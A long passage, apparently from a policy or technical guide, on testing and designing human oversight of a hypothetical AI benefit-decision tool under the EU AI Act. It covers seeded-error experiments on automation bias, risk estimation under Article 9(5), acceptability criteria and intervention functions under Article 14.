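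A realistic error rate makes the test slow. If one refusal in ten is wrong, each caseworker has to review 120 refusals to encounter 12 errors, which comes to 5,760 reviews for the whole group. At 20 files a day, that takes each caseworker six days. It would take 30 days if the test also kept the tool's normal mix, in which only a fifth of applications are refused. Most providers will have to leave out some of the grants, even though refusals will then come up more often than they do in real work.

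Recruiting more caseworkers and giving each one fewer refusals to review reduces the total number of reviews. With six seeded errors per caseworker, the design effect falls to 1.25 and the provider needs 77 caseworkers, who review only 4,620 refusals between them.

The control group requires additional caseworkers. With another 48 and the invented results above, the excess error would be 40 points, give or take about 6. Splitting the results widens the margin of error by a similar amount. If half the seeded errors concern self-employed applicants, the margin for that half is also about 6 points.

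The formula also assumes that the seeded errors are typical. If all 48 caseworkers see the same 12, the result could depend on a few odd files. The provider should build a larger collection and give each caseworker a different random selection. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends that airports use a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find.

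Twelve errors are far too few to judge an individual caseworker, whose rate would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. Airports need around 100 seeded images per screener for a reliable score. The provider should keep individual results from managers, both because the results are unreliable and because of how managers might use them.

### What spoils a test

Telling participants what a test is about can change its results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a study in which some participants were told beforehand that the AI could make mistakes. Of that group, 93% later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the rest, and the warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The provider should therefore tell caseworkers only what they would hear in normal use. It can ask them to agree in advance to a study that withholds some details,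 then explain everything afterwards.

Dong and colleagues told their experts to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them, but didn't mention the seeded errors. The experts distinguished seeded errors from sound scores fairly well. In a random pair of one seeded error and one sound score, they would have agreed less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The instruction to verify may have helped, so a provider should include it in a test only if users of the real tool will get the same instruction.

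Caseworkers will still know that they are in a test. Being watched probably makes them more careful, while knowing that no real applicant will lose money may make them less careful. There is no good reason to assume that the first effect is larger, so the result is not necessarily a minimum for automation bias in real use.

**Too many errors.** A high error rate makes oversight look better in the test than it will be in the office, because people who keep finding mistakes become wary and people tend to miss things that are rare. The later part of the mammography experiment had three times the benefit tool's error rate for refusals. Seeding more errors saves money, since caseworkers get through their 12 errors sooner. A provider that can't afford a realistic rate throughout should run at least part of the test at 10% and compare the results at the two rates.

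Students standing in for professionals are useful for finding faults in the test itself, but not for producing its result. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy in reading X-rays by 9.6 points among students and by 4.8 points across all participants, including students, so the professionals must have lost less than 4.8 points. Students would probably make the benefit tool look worse than it is, because they don't know benefit law. But they also haven't spent a year getting used to the tool and have no manager to please, which could make it look better than it is.

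Coding testers became much less likely to refuse dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so an hour-long test could miss most of the problem. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to keep their performance from declining. Yet *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. The benefit tool's test should run for several days, with the seeded errors spread randomly, so that the provider can compare the first day with the last, although this still won't show what happens after a year.

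### Seeding errors in live work

Seeding errors during normal work would solve several of these problems at once. Caseworkers would be doing their real job for months, with no test to remind them to be careful. Airports routinely test screeners this way with fictional weapons, and the screener finds out immediately whether a weapon was fictional.

The airport method is fairly safe because missing a fictional weapon harms nobody. But if a caseworker approved a wrong refusal planted in a real applicant's case, the applicant could lose the benefit. For this reason, AESIA wants the forced error mode to work only in test environments.

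That rule is right for real applications, but it seems too strict for fictional ones. An authority could add fictional applicants to the caseworkers' queue and block the system from sending them letters or payments. Changing the recommendation on a real application and relying on software to intercept the decision would be riskier. If the interception failed, an entitled applicant would get a refusal letter because of a test.

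Fictional applicants need safeguards too:

- The authority should tell caseworkers and their representatives that it seeds errors, but not when.
- It should reveal each seeded error soon after the decision, so that nobody wastes time on it or learns a false lesson from it.
- It should keep these cases out of its statistics, out of any data used to retrain the tool, and out of the database where the manager found the scores.
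- It should reduce the quota to allow for them, because otherwise real applicants get less of the caseworker's time.

None of this can replace a test before release, since by then the tool is already affecting real applicants.

### Checklists or experiments

Authorities and auditors face a related choice when they check whether a system complies with the Act. They can use checklists, which are simple but may not work, or test empirically whether oversight is effective, which takes a lot of resources and depends on the context (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*).

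Checklists for Article 14 already exist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* contains questions about who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it happens and whether overseers are adequately trained.

A small provider can afford a checklist, and two auditors who use the same one are likely to reach the same answer. They can find a missing override button without running an experiment. Checklists can also reveal problems that an experiment with individual caseworkers would miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tried out a template for documenting oversight on four examples. In the hiring example, the template showed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the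 other.

But the benefit tool could pass every item on such a list while its caseworkers accept 60% of wrong refusals. A training certificate is weak evidence that people can oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires. The EDPS describes effective oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

Experiments also have problems, several of which Langer and colleagues raise. A result from one authority may not hold at another with twice the quota. The relevant standards are difficult to turn into measurable criteria, so there is no agreed pass mark. It's also unclear when a provider should repeat the test. Langer and colleagues see these difficulties as part of a wider shift in regulation, from ensuring good products to ensuring good combinations of technology, people and organisations.

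In later work, Gaube and colleagues, including Langer and Baum, still describe compliance criteria as difficult to put into practice. At the 2025 Schloss Dagstuhl seminar that led to their paper, one working group suggested comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). The provider's control group instead removes the tool and keeps the caseworker. Without a caseworker, all the benefit tool's wrong refusals would stand, so an over-reliance rate of 60% means that oversight stops 40% of them. The seminar participants also planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

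For a high-risk system, the case for an experiment seems stronger, at least where people decide many similar cases and someone can establish the right answers. The provider can use a checklist first, to catch faults such as a missing override button before it recruits 96 caseworkers. It should then run the full experiment before the first release and write down in the test plan what would trigger another. Both a new model and a redesigned screen should do so, because a new model makes different mistakes and a redesigned screen can change how people read the output. A deployer with an unusual quota or many new staff could run a smaller test using the forced error mode, mainly to see whether its caseworkers do much worse than those in the provider's experiment.

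## Estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable

The provider knows from its test that caseworkers accept 60% of the benefit tool's wrong refusals. It still has to work out how many applicants this harms, and whether it may sell a tool that harms that many.

### From a wrong output to harm

When a person checks a system's output, four things have to happen before anyone comes to harm. The system makes an error, the person accepts it, nothing corrects it in time, and someone suffers as a result. The provider can estimate each probability separately, always assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply them:

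harms per year = cases × P(error) × P(acceptance) × P(no correction) × P(harm)

This fits the definition of risk in CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18228. A note there says that probability includes exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

The benefit tool wrongly recommends refusing 200 of 10,000 applications a year, so the probability of an error is 2%. Caseworkers accept 60% of these recommendations, which gives 120 wrongful refusals a year. If 10% of those applicants win an appeal and half of the others miss a rent payment, the formula gives 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 54 missed payments. But if an appeal takes six months, it comes too late to prevent a missed payment, so the provider should not count it as a correction for this harm. The result then rises to 60.

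The answer also depends on what counts as harm. Under the draft, harm includes any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no "material or immaterial detriment". The Act's preamble names social protection among the rights that benefit systems may infringe. A wrongful refusal is therefore probably a harm in itself, even if the applicant's sister pays the rent. For that harm, the provider can stop multiplying after acceptance, which gives an estimate of 120.

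Appeals correct fewer errors than a provider might hope. In *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks*, MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues (2024) describe Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C., whom parents and colleagues rated highly. She lost her job over a low performance score based on falsified student results, and her appeal failed. MacLaren and colleagues also note that going to court takes money, expertise and effort.

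### How much of the harm comes from over-reliance

Some of the 120 applicants would have been wrongly refused even without the tool, because caseworkers also make mistakes. Suppose the provider runs the tool on applications that the authority decided before it had the tool, and specialists recheck the results and find that caseworkers had wrongly refused 25% of the entitled applicants whom the tool would have recommended refusing. At that rate, caseworkers would have wrongly refused 50 of the 200 applicants without the tool, so the other 70 wrongful refusals come from over-reliance.

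| | Caseworkers alone | With the tool | With the tool and further measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 200 wrongly refused | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Wrongful refusals a year | 50 | 120 | 80 |
| Of these, from over-reliance | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The last column assumes that changes to the screen, workflow and training reduce acceptance to 40%. Wrongful refusals then fall by a third, and those caused by over-reliance fall by more than half.

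The number of wrongful refusals due to over-reliance is less certain than the total. The control group in the provider's test wrongly refused only 20% of such applicants, which would mean that over-reliance caused 80 of the 120 wrongful refusals instead of 70. The old decisions come from real work, but the control group is the fairer comparison with the 60% because both come from the same test. The provider should record both results. It should also carry over the test's margin of error of 5 points either way on the acceptance rate, which puts the total between 110 and 130 wrongful refusals.

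### Counting the human check as perfect

A common mistake is to write "a caseworker reviews every refusal" in the risk file and rate harm as very unlikely. This effectively sets the probability of acceptance to zero, which removes all 120 wrongful refusals from the estimate.

A more careful provider can still underestimate the risk by using the caseworkers' accuracy without the tool. Caseworkers deciding on their own wrongly refuse 25% of these applicants, so the provider expects 50 wrongful refusals. The true number is more than twice that, because the tool's recommendation changes how caseworkers decide.

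Adding a second caseworker can lead to the same error. If the second also accepted 60% of wrong refusals, independently of the first, only 72 would remain. But she sees the same recommendation and plausible reasons, and she knows that a colleague has already agreed. If she approves 90% of the wrong refusals that the first caseworker approved, 108 remain. The provider has to measure how the second caseworker performs on cases the first has already approved.

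### Where misuse enters the estimate

Misuse can change any part of the calculation. A clerk who types zero for an unknown income causes more errors. The manager's ranking makes caseworkers accept more of those errors, and a chatbot's invented reason in the refusal letter makes a successful appeal less likely. Running the tool on existing recipients increases the number of cases.

Suppose managers rank staff in offices that handle a quarter of the applications, and acceptance there rises to 80%. Those offices wrongly refuse 40 of their 50 affected applicants, and the others refuse 90 of 150. Total wrongful refusals rise from 120 to 130, before counting any harm to the caseworkers. A provider that treated the ranking purely as a staff matter would miss the ten additional refusals.

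For many misuses, the provider doesn't know the probability but can still give a range. If the fraud unit starts using low scores as grounds for suspicion, it might investigate 20 applicants a year or 400. Hiding individual scores from the unit makes sense at either end of that range, so the provider doesn't need a better estimate first. If the right measure differed between the two ends, the provider should either get more data or plan for the higher number.

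If the provider can't estimate even a range for the probability of a misuse, it should start with severity. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers who can't estimate a probability to list the possible consequences and use those in their decisions. For the benefit tool, the provider could rank misuses by how many people they affect, how much those people lose and whether anyone can undo the loss. It should also consider how vulnerable those people are. Under the draft, people can be a vulnerable group if they depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, as many benefit applicants do.

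The provider can then work out the worst credible case, the worst result that ordinary motives could produce. Suppose the authority already pays 50,000 people and, under pressure to cut spending, runs the tool on all of them. With the usual 2% error rate and 60% acceptance, 600 people would wrongly lose their income, five times as many as in a year of normal use. The error rate could well be higher, because nobody tested the tool on existing recipients. The provider may think this unlikely, but the possible harm to 600 people is a good reason to block this use technically rather than rely on a sentence in the manual.

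If a provider assumed that every misuse was certain to happen instead of estimating how likely each one is, it would divert attention from serious misuses to minor ones and might neglect a common problem it could easily have measured.

### What Article 9(5) requires

Under Article 9(5), someone must judge that both the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable.

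The provider needs to judge the remaining risk both for each hazard and overall, because either judgement alone can miss a problem. If the provider divided the 80 remaining wrongful refusals among eight types of applicant, it would have eight hazards with about ten victims each, and every one might look tolerable. The overall judgement should catch this. But a single total could conceal that most of the 80 applicants are self-employed or belong to one ethnic group. MacLaren and colleagues describe a Wisconsin system for predicting school dropout. When it predicted that a pupil would drop out, it was wrong almost three quarters of the time, and more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones.

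The overall risk isn't a simple sum, since nobody can add a lost promotion to a lost benefit. Several risks can also affect the same person. An applicant might wrongly lose the benefit, come under investigation because of the same low score and get a letter with an invented reason. A provider that assesses these risks one at a time will miss their combined effect on her.

On the most natural reading, the duty to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible is separate from the requirement to stay within the provider's limit. If a feasible change to the screen would cut the 80 to 60, the provider would still have to make it, even though 80 is already within the limit.

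### Who decides

The article doesn't specify who makes the judgement, but in practice it is the provider, which has to establish the risk management system. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that most providers of high-risk systems also carry out their own conformity assessment. A national authority can later investigate and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, but by then applicants may already have lost money.

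Under EU data protection law, by contrast, an organisation must consult the supervisory authority before going ahead if a high risk to individuals remains after mitigation (Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2025). The authority that uses the benefit tool may well have to do this for its own data processing. But the duty wouldn't fall on the provider as such, and the consultation might come only after the sale.

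For railways, the EU defines the risk acceptance criteria in a Commission regulation, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk acceptance criteria*. Under prEN 18228, each provider sets its own. The draft defines acceptable risk as a level accepted in context "based on the current values of society", and it is odd for a software company to determine that alone. The draft describes consultation as useful for defining the criteria, and it recognises charities and advocacy groups as representatives of the people affected. An annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, but evidence that 80 people will wrongly lose a benefit can't show whether society accepts that harm.

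### Three readings of "acceptable"

**Reasonableness and cost-benefit.** In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised the Commission's original proposal for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They argued that a provider can always add one more measure, so it needs a principle for deciding when to stop.

Their main evidence is the history of medical device regulation. In 2010 the Commission objected to the version of ISO 14971 that let manufacturers take cost into account. ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks without "room for economic considerations". The industry group for device certification bodies reported uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude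 that a strict rule can make companies hide trade-offs that a reasonableness test would make them explain.

Under a cost-benefit test, the provider keeps adding measures as long as each prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose another change to the benefit tool would prevent 20 wrongful refusals and cost €50,000 a year. If each applicant would otherwise lose €3,000, the change prevents €60,000 of losses and the provider must make it. If each would lose only €2,000, the change prevents €40,000 of losses and the provider can stop. The applicants are equally entitled to the benefit in both cases, and counting only the money may understate how much losing €2,000 harms a poor household.

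Some lawyers would also weigh the remaining risk against the system's usefulness. The tool recommends granting some valid applications that caseworkers working alone would have wrongly refused. If it prevents 40 of those refusals but adds 30 others through over-reliance, there are ten fewer wrongful refusals overall. Medical device law allows this kind of comparison, but there the patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit. Here, the applicants wrongly refused because of over-reliance would be different people from those the tool helped.

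The final wording doesn't settle the matter. Lawmakers replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" and limited the article to risks that providers can reasonably reduce. But they didn't adopt Parliament's proposal that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and Article 9(5) mentions neither cost nor usefulness. The case for using cost-benefit analysis is stronger when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable than when deciding whether a provider may skip a feasible design change because of its price.

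A provider could instead argue that it follows current good practice. The draft requires providers to take the state of the art into account, defined as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This gives them a realistic benchmark that should rise as methods improve. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino call the idea so vague that it is circular, because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares it to a pressure valve, since a company that meets it can say it has reduced the risk as far as possible. The benchmark seems especially weak for over-reliance, because matching competitors proves very little if none of them has measured how often caseworkers accept wrong refusals.

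**Strict protection of rights.** On this view, no wrongful refusal is acceptable, because each applicant has a legal right to the money. Lawyers distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. The draft includes both terms. A wrongful refusal is hard to justify even as a limit on a qualified right, because a mistake serves no legitimate aim.

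Taken literally, the strict view would rule out the benefit tool, but it would also rule out the caseworkers, who make 50 of the same mistakes without it. The view is more convincing as a limit on what "acceptable" means. A provider that accepts a residual risk of 80 wrongful refusals has decided that it may sell the tool, but all 80 refusals are still unlawful, and each applicant keeps the right to have hers reversed.

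### Can a provider score interference with a right?

Critics object that the method comes from product safety and doesn't suit fundamental rights. Orwat and colleagues argue that rights such as dignity and non-discrimination are ambiguous until someone interprets them. Choosing a metric, combining different risks into one number and setting an acceptable level are value judgements. Courts usually make such judgements afterwards, on the facts of a particular case, and their rulings are difficult to turn into general rules that a provider can apply in advance.

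AESIA's guide scores risk by multiplying probability by impact. The guide's example sets a limit of 4, so a grave violation with an impact score of 4 is acceptable if its probability score is 1. It gets the same result as a minor violation that scores 2 on both, although nobody has decided that the two are equally bad.

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, contrast this approach with a binary one, in which an action either violates a right or doesn't. They consider it reductionist to look only at harm, but they still see a need for workable criteria of severity. Such criteria seem necessary, because a provider with limited time must decide whether to fix the wrongful refusals or the misspelt letters first.

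The draft addresses part of the objection. Under the draft, severity need not be a number, and intangible interference counts as harm. A five-page annex covers how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interference with them. But the annex is informative, so a provider can comply with the standard without following it. The Council of Europe has gone further with HUDERIA, a guidance document that combines human rights standards with technical risk management.

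MacLaren and colleagues, who wrote their examples for the people drafting the standards, offer a more practical reply. They accept that risks to fundamental rights cannot be eliminated entirely, but they don't see this as a reason to stop managing them. Refusing to estimate the number of wrongful refusals would not protect any applicants. The figure of 120 is a count of people, so it is useful even to someone who rejects every attempt to score the harm to them.

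The complaint about who decides is harder to answer. The European Ombudsman has noted that CEN and CENELEC face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer groups ANEC and BEUC, opposes any delegation of lawmaking to standards bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions, and that most experts saw prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part.

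prEN 18228 sets no levels of acceptable risk, so engineers on a committee don't decide how many wrongful refusals are tolerable. Companies decide instead, and they have more to gain from a lenient answer. They may also not know how to make the decision. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many didn't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour reasonableness, but they want regulators to provide detailed guidance or be involved, and the people affected to have a real say. Something like this seems necessary whichever reading prevails.

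### Deciding about the 80

Some reasons for calling 80 wrongful refusals acceptable are plainly bad. They are 0.8% of applications, but also 4% of recommended refusals and 40% of wrongly recommended ones, so the provider shouldn't call them acceptable just because one of these percentages is low. The fall from 120 shows that the measures work, but not that the remaining 80 are tolerable. The provider also can't cite the caseworker's final say as a reason, because the calculation already includes her behaviour.

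To justify accepting the risk on better grounds, the provider should first list the feasible design changes it hasn't made and explain why each would fail to reduce the risk. It should then compare the 80 with the 50 that caseworkers would have caused alone, check whether the remaining errors fall mainly on one group, and find out how quickly the authority can reverse a wrongful refusal. Welfare charities and former applicants should comment on the limit before the provider adopts it.

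On these figures, the provider shouldn't yet call the risk acceptable. The tool still adds 30 wrongful refusals among these applicants, and the provider would have to show that no feasible design change could prevent more of them. Matching the authority's earlier total of 50 wouldn't automatically be enough either, because those refusals were wrongful too. If a charity objects to the limit and the provider keeps it, the risk file should record both the objection and the provider's answer, so that a national authority can later judge whether the answer was adequate.

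## Designing human oversight and the power to intervene

The benefit tool's main safeguard is the caseworker, but in the provider's test caseworkers accepted 60% of the wrong refusals. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for designing that safeguard, so the provider has to work out what caseworkers must be able to do, how much time they need and what might stop them from acting.

### Article 14 as a design brief

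Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the help of suitable interface tools. A sentence in the manual can't satisfy this design duty. Article 14(1) doesn't require a person to approve every output. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes the question of whether a human remains in control of individual decisions, which makes sense for hiring but goes further than the article does.

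*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) takes almost the opposite view, defining an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision. It argues that real supervision of this kind can protect people better than perfunctory approval of each case. Under its definition, the caseworker isn't an overseer, because she takes part in deciding every application. Gaube and colleagues allow the same person to be both user and overseer, which is closer to how a benefits office will staff the work.

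But the stricter definition exposes a gap, because a caseworker who sees one file at a time can't notice that the tool wrongly refuses self-employed people far more often than employees. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, "systemic" oversight of patterns, which can lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The benefit tool also needs someone in the systemic role, such as an analyst who examines each month's refusals.

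Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements an accurate system and can't replace one. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, treats oversight as a risk control that the provider must verify within its risk management system. For each remaining risk, then, the provider should be able to name the person who can reduce it and the action they would take. For example, a caseworker can reduce wrong refusals by reading files but can't do anything about the manager's ranking.

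Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The better reading is that a provider may leave to the deployer only what it can't build itself, because Article 9(5) puts design first, although "either one or both", read literally, would let it leave everything to the deployer. For example, the provider can make the screen show the payslip beside the recommendation, but has to leave hiring more caseworkers to the deployer. As in Article 9(5), the test is technical feasibility, and the text doesn't mention cost.

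Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be in a position to do.

| Ability | What it could mean for the benefit tool |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The caseworker knows that the tool is weakest on self-employed income and can see when its behaviour changes |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | She knows what share of wrong refusals her colleagues accepted in the test |
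| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of being entitled |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant the benefit against the recommendation without asking anyone |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A team leader can switch off the recommendations while applications keep moving |

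The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can vary the detail. A caseworker doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics, and a stop function matters less for a tool that only makes recommendations than for a robot. But the phrase qualifies the list in paragraph 4, while paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without that qualification. A provider could not justify preventing caseworkers from overriding a refusal by calling the override disproportionate, because without it they would have no effective oversight. Proportionality also requires stronger measures for more autonomous systems.

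Point (b) only requires that people can remain aware of automation bias. VDE's summary, "prevention of automation bias", overstates this requirement, because someone who is fully aware of the bias can still approve a wrong refusal.

The paragraph doesn't cover the overseer's working conditions either. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) examine whether oversight under the Act can make decisions fairer by correcting errors, making someone accountable and bringing in empathy. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. One reason they give is that it lacks provisions on the organisation around the overseer and the duration of oversight.

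### Three kinds of oversight

Draft prEN 18229-3 sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The clause names here come from DIN's published table of contents, and the explanations are inferences from those names. The "Reaction timeframe" clause comes before the three categories, which suggests that the provider should first work out how much time a person has to react and then choose among them.

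A person can prevent a harm only if she can notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. If the authority sends its refusal letters overnight and the applicant's rent is due in two weeks, a caseworker who needs 20 minutes to do this has plenty of time.

In retrospective review, a reviewer checks outputs afterwards, often only a sample, and may have days or weeks to do so. This suits large numbers of decisions that do little harm or that the authority can easily undo. According to EDPS, its two main weaknesses are that the harm may already have happened and that people outside the sample get no protection. If the authority rechecked a random 5% of its refusals, it would find about six of the year's 120 wrongful ones. The review would still be useful, because if all six involved freelancers' invoices, the provider would know where to look for the fault. EDPS recommends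 checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

With alert-triggered intervention, people do other work until the system alerts them. This method suits rare problems that leave a detectable sign. EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that hands a case to a person when income records conflict with the income the applicant declared. The person may have minutes or hours to respond, but needs some of that time to catch up on a case she hasn't been following. The method fails when no alert comes. EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases by itself, since it may not detect them, and even a system that detects high uncertainty needs an explicit mechanism for passing the case on. People also stop reading alerts when there are too many. A file without an alert looks safe, so caseworkers will probably check it less carefully than they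 would if there were no alerts at all.

Continuous monitoring means watching the system as it works. It suits processes that a person can steer as they unfold, such as driving, though the person may have only seconds to react. The usual failure is inattention. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. According to EDPS, investigators also criticised Uber's system for doing too little to ensure the driver was paying attention. Her job required her to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened and then react at a critical moment, which people do badly.

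The headings do not make clear how to classify the work of a caseworker who approves every decision in advance. She examines an output the tool has already produced, so the draft may count her work as retrospective review even though the decision hasn't yet taken effect. An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, also covers human oversight, but DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as guidance, and following it would not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

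### Four ways to intervene

The draft has a separate clause for each of four functions: disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition". The first three words come from Article 14(4)(d). The definitions in the table are again inferred, and the last column shows how each function could nominally exist but be useless in practice.

| Function | What happens with the benefit tool | How it could fail |
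|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The caseworker decides from the file as if there were no recommendation | She sees the score before the file and can't forget it |
| Override | She enters "grant" instead of "refuse" before the letter goes out | An overnight update restores the tool's answer |
| Reverse | She undoes a refusal that has already taken effect | The housing office has acted on the refusal and never hears of the change |
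| Safe state | The tool stops scoring, and applications go to caseworkers without recommendations | The authority no longer has enough staff who can decide unaided |

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such functions "pseudo-options", because the person only seems to influence the outcome. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, and that mere presence isn't enough. The provider should therefore test how each function affects the applicant. For an override, that means checking the letter and the payment as well as what appears on the screen.

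People also have to know how to use the function. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots knew too little about MCAS and had too little training, and the EDPS says they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

A stop button can be dangerous when people depend on the system. The guide from AESIA uses a smart insulin pump as one of its two running examples. If such a pump simply stopped, a patient with type 1 diabetes would get no insulin, which can become life-threatening within hours. A better safe state might be a fixed dose that a doctor set in advance. An AI agent may stop halfway through a task, for example after deleting a file but before saving the new version, so its safe state has to include finishing or undoing the step. *Regulating AI Agents*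 argues more generally that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents.

Stopping the benefit tool can also harm people. If applications wait until someone repairs it, entitled people go without money, just as they would after a wrong refusal. The provider should choose the safe state by considering who would be harmed while the system is off. It should also decide how much of the tool each person may stop. For instance, a caseworker could remove the recommendation from one file, and a team leader could remove recommendations for a whole type of applicant.

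### When nobody can react in time

Some systems act faster than anyone can follow, and others act while the overseer is asleep. The draft evidently allows for such cases, since it has a short clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Assigning a person to oversee these systems anyway would be the worst solution, because it would add someone to blame without making anyone safer.

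Sometimes the provider can make the system wait before it acts. The benefit tool could hold each refusal for a day before the letter goes out, which would do applicants very little harm. Where waiting would itself do harm, the provider can set hard limits in advance. An insulin pump could have a maximum dose that its software can't exceed, whatever the model recommends. VDE says providers must build in constraints that the system can't override, and Gaube and colleagues suggest setting guardrails before deployment for systems of many interacting models, where live oversight may be infeasible.

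People can still oversee such a system, but over days instead of seconds, by studying its record and changing its limits. AESIA's guide sensibly adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the testing and governance must be. If delay, limits and testing don't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the provider shouldn't sell the system for that use.

### Whether the caseworkers have enough time

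A provider can check with simple arithmetic whether the planned oversight is possible. The benefit tool recommends 2,000 refusals a year. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to read a file properly and decide, the work takes:

2,000 × 20 minutes = 40,000 minutes ≈ 667 hours a year

Suppose the authority has budgeted 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes. That leaves 6 minutes for each file.

The provider's test results no longer apply at that speed. The caseworkers in the test handled 20 files a day, about 20 minutes each, and still accepted 60% of the wrong refusals. Nobody has measured how many they would accept with 6 minutes per file. If acceptance rose to 80%, there would be 160 wrongful refusals a year instead of 120.

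Time per refusal would also fall below the average in busy months. Spread evenly, the budget gives about 17 hours a month for 167 refusals. In a month with twice as many, caseworkers would have 3 minutes for each refusal. The 667 hours also cover only the recommended refusals. Caseworkers have to decide the other 8,000 applications too, and even 5 minutes for each would double the total.

With 200 hours, caseworkers can read 600 files properly. If they pick them at random, those files will contain about 60 of the 200 wrong recommendations. Alerts could raise that number. Suppose the tool flags 300 refusals as doubtful and 120 of them are wrong. Reading those takes 100 hours, which leaves enough time to read a random 300 of the other 1,700 files, containing about 14 more errors. Caseworkers would then have a fair chance of catching about 134 errors instead of 60.

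That still leaves 1,400 files that nobody has read properly, with 66 entitled applicants among them. The authority shouldn't refuse any of these 1,400 people. It could grant all their applications, but it would then pay more than 1,300 people who aren't entitled. It could let them wait, but the backlog would grow by 1,400 files every year. The remaining choice is to pay for the missing 467 hours, less than a third of a full-time job, which doesn't seem much compared with what the tool presumably saves. The provider can't make the authority spend the money, but it can calculate the hours before the sale and make them a condition of use.

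### Conflicting duties and the authority to overrule

The draft mentions "conflict" in the same clause as overload. "Conflict" probably refers to overseers whose tasks or instructions work against each other, though the heading doesn't make this clear. The caseworker has such a conflict if the authority measures her by the number of files she closes, since every override takes time.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had the formal power to change the category, but in some offices this power had little practical effect. EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

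In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported, and discrepancies led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. They had the power to stop a wrong notice and, according to the EDPS, understood enough to do so. But many processed notices without a proper review, partly because management had set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

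A better screen would not have fixed either case, but a provider can still design for such pressures by letting a caseworker override a refusal without a supervisor's approval, or at least by requiring the same approval for accepting the refusal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, adds that designers can make the work meaningful enough that people want to do it well, though they can't prevent ill intentions.

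### Two people for biometric identification

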